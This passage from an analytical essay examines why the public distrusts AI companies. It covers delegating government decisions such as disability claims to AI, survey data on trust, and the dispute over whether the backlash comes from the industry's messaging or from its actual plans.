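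Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear when AI drives a car but less clear when it works in a government office. Suppose a state uses AI to decide which disability claims to pay, and an official approves the results in batches of a thousand. Deciding a claim is a task, and an elected governor is still in charge. Yet the AI now determines how the state treats its disabled residents, and after a few years nobody in the office may know how to decide a claim without it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that people will one day not understand the finance, politics and science that govern their lives. If that happens, they could lose control without anyone having voted to hand it over.

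Most of the public opposes the idea even in the cases Amodei considers easiest. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 51% of experts but only 13% of the public said they would one day trust AI with important decisions. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about medical scans suggest that a better safety record would not persuade most people to remove the human. Amodei expects people to change their minds as they get used to the technology, and they may, but for now they seem to value having a person involved for its own sake, or because a person can be held to account.

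Of the three ideas, this one does the least to address the public's worries, and it probably adds to them. That week Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

### The message or the plan

Some AI leaders blame part of the industry's unpopularity on the way its members talk. Mills reported that they were privately frustrated by rhetoric about handing decisions to AI, because they feared it was adding to the backlash. If they are right, the industry could help itself by describing its work differently. This view has some merit, because executives' own words have given their opponents material. Within a few days, Moore had turned the dispute over decisions into a sermon.

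Critics answer that people dislike what the companies plan to do. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, wrote on X that OpenAI's economic ideas would take enormous political effort. Without that effort, he wrote, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Monsanto's failed advertising campaign in Europe also counts against the industry's diagnosis, because Monsanto improved its wording without telling people who would benefit from its crops or who would be responsible for them.

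The industry's diagnosis best fits the dispute over decisions, where the companies' leaders differ more in their language than in their products. It doesn't fit jobs and data centres well. For example, a Monterey Park resident who voted against a data centre near her home was objecting to the building itself. Microsoft's promise to pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity answered such complaints better than a slogan, because it would change what the company does.

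Hostility towards executives has occasionally turned violent, most clearly in April, when a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home. He had written about extinction, which many insiders also fear. One attack is very weak evidence about the millions of Americans who distrust AI companies. They have mostly expressed their opposition through votes, petitions and public meetings, and it would be unfair to treat criticism of the companies as a step towards violence.

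Leicht suggested the industry could prove it was serious by putting its political money and lobbying skill behind its own proposals. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Goldman that he welcomed OpenAI's support for audits and incident reporting. But he noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, which was attacking Alex Bores for a law based on similar ideas. Calvin hoped the paper meant such attacks would end.
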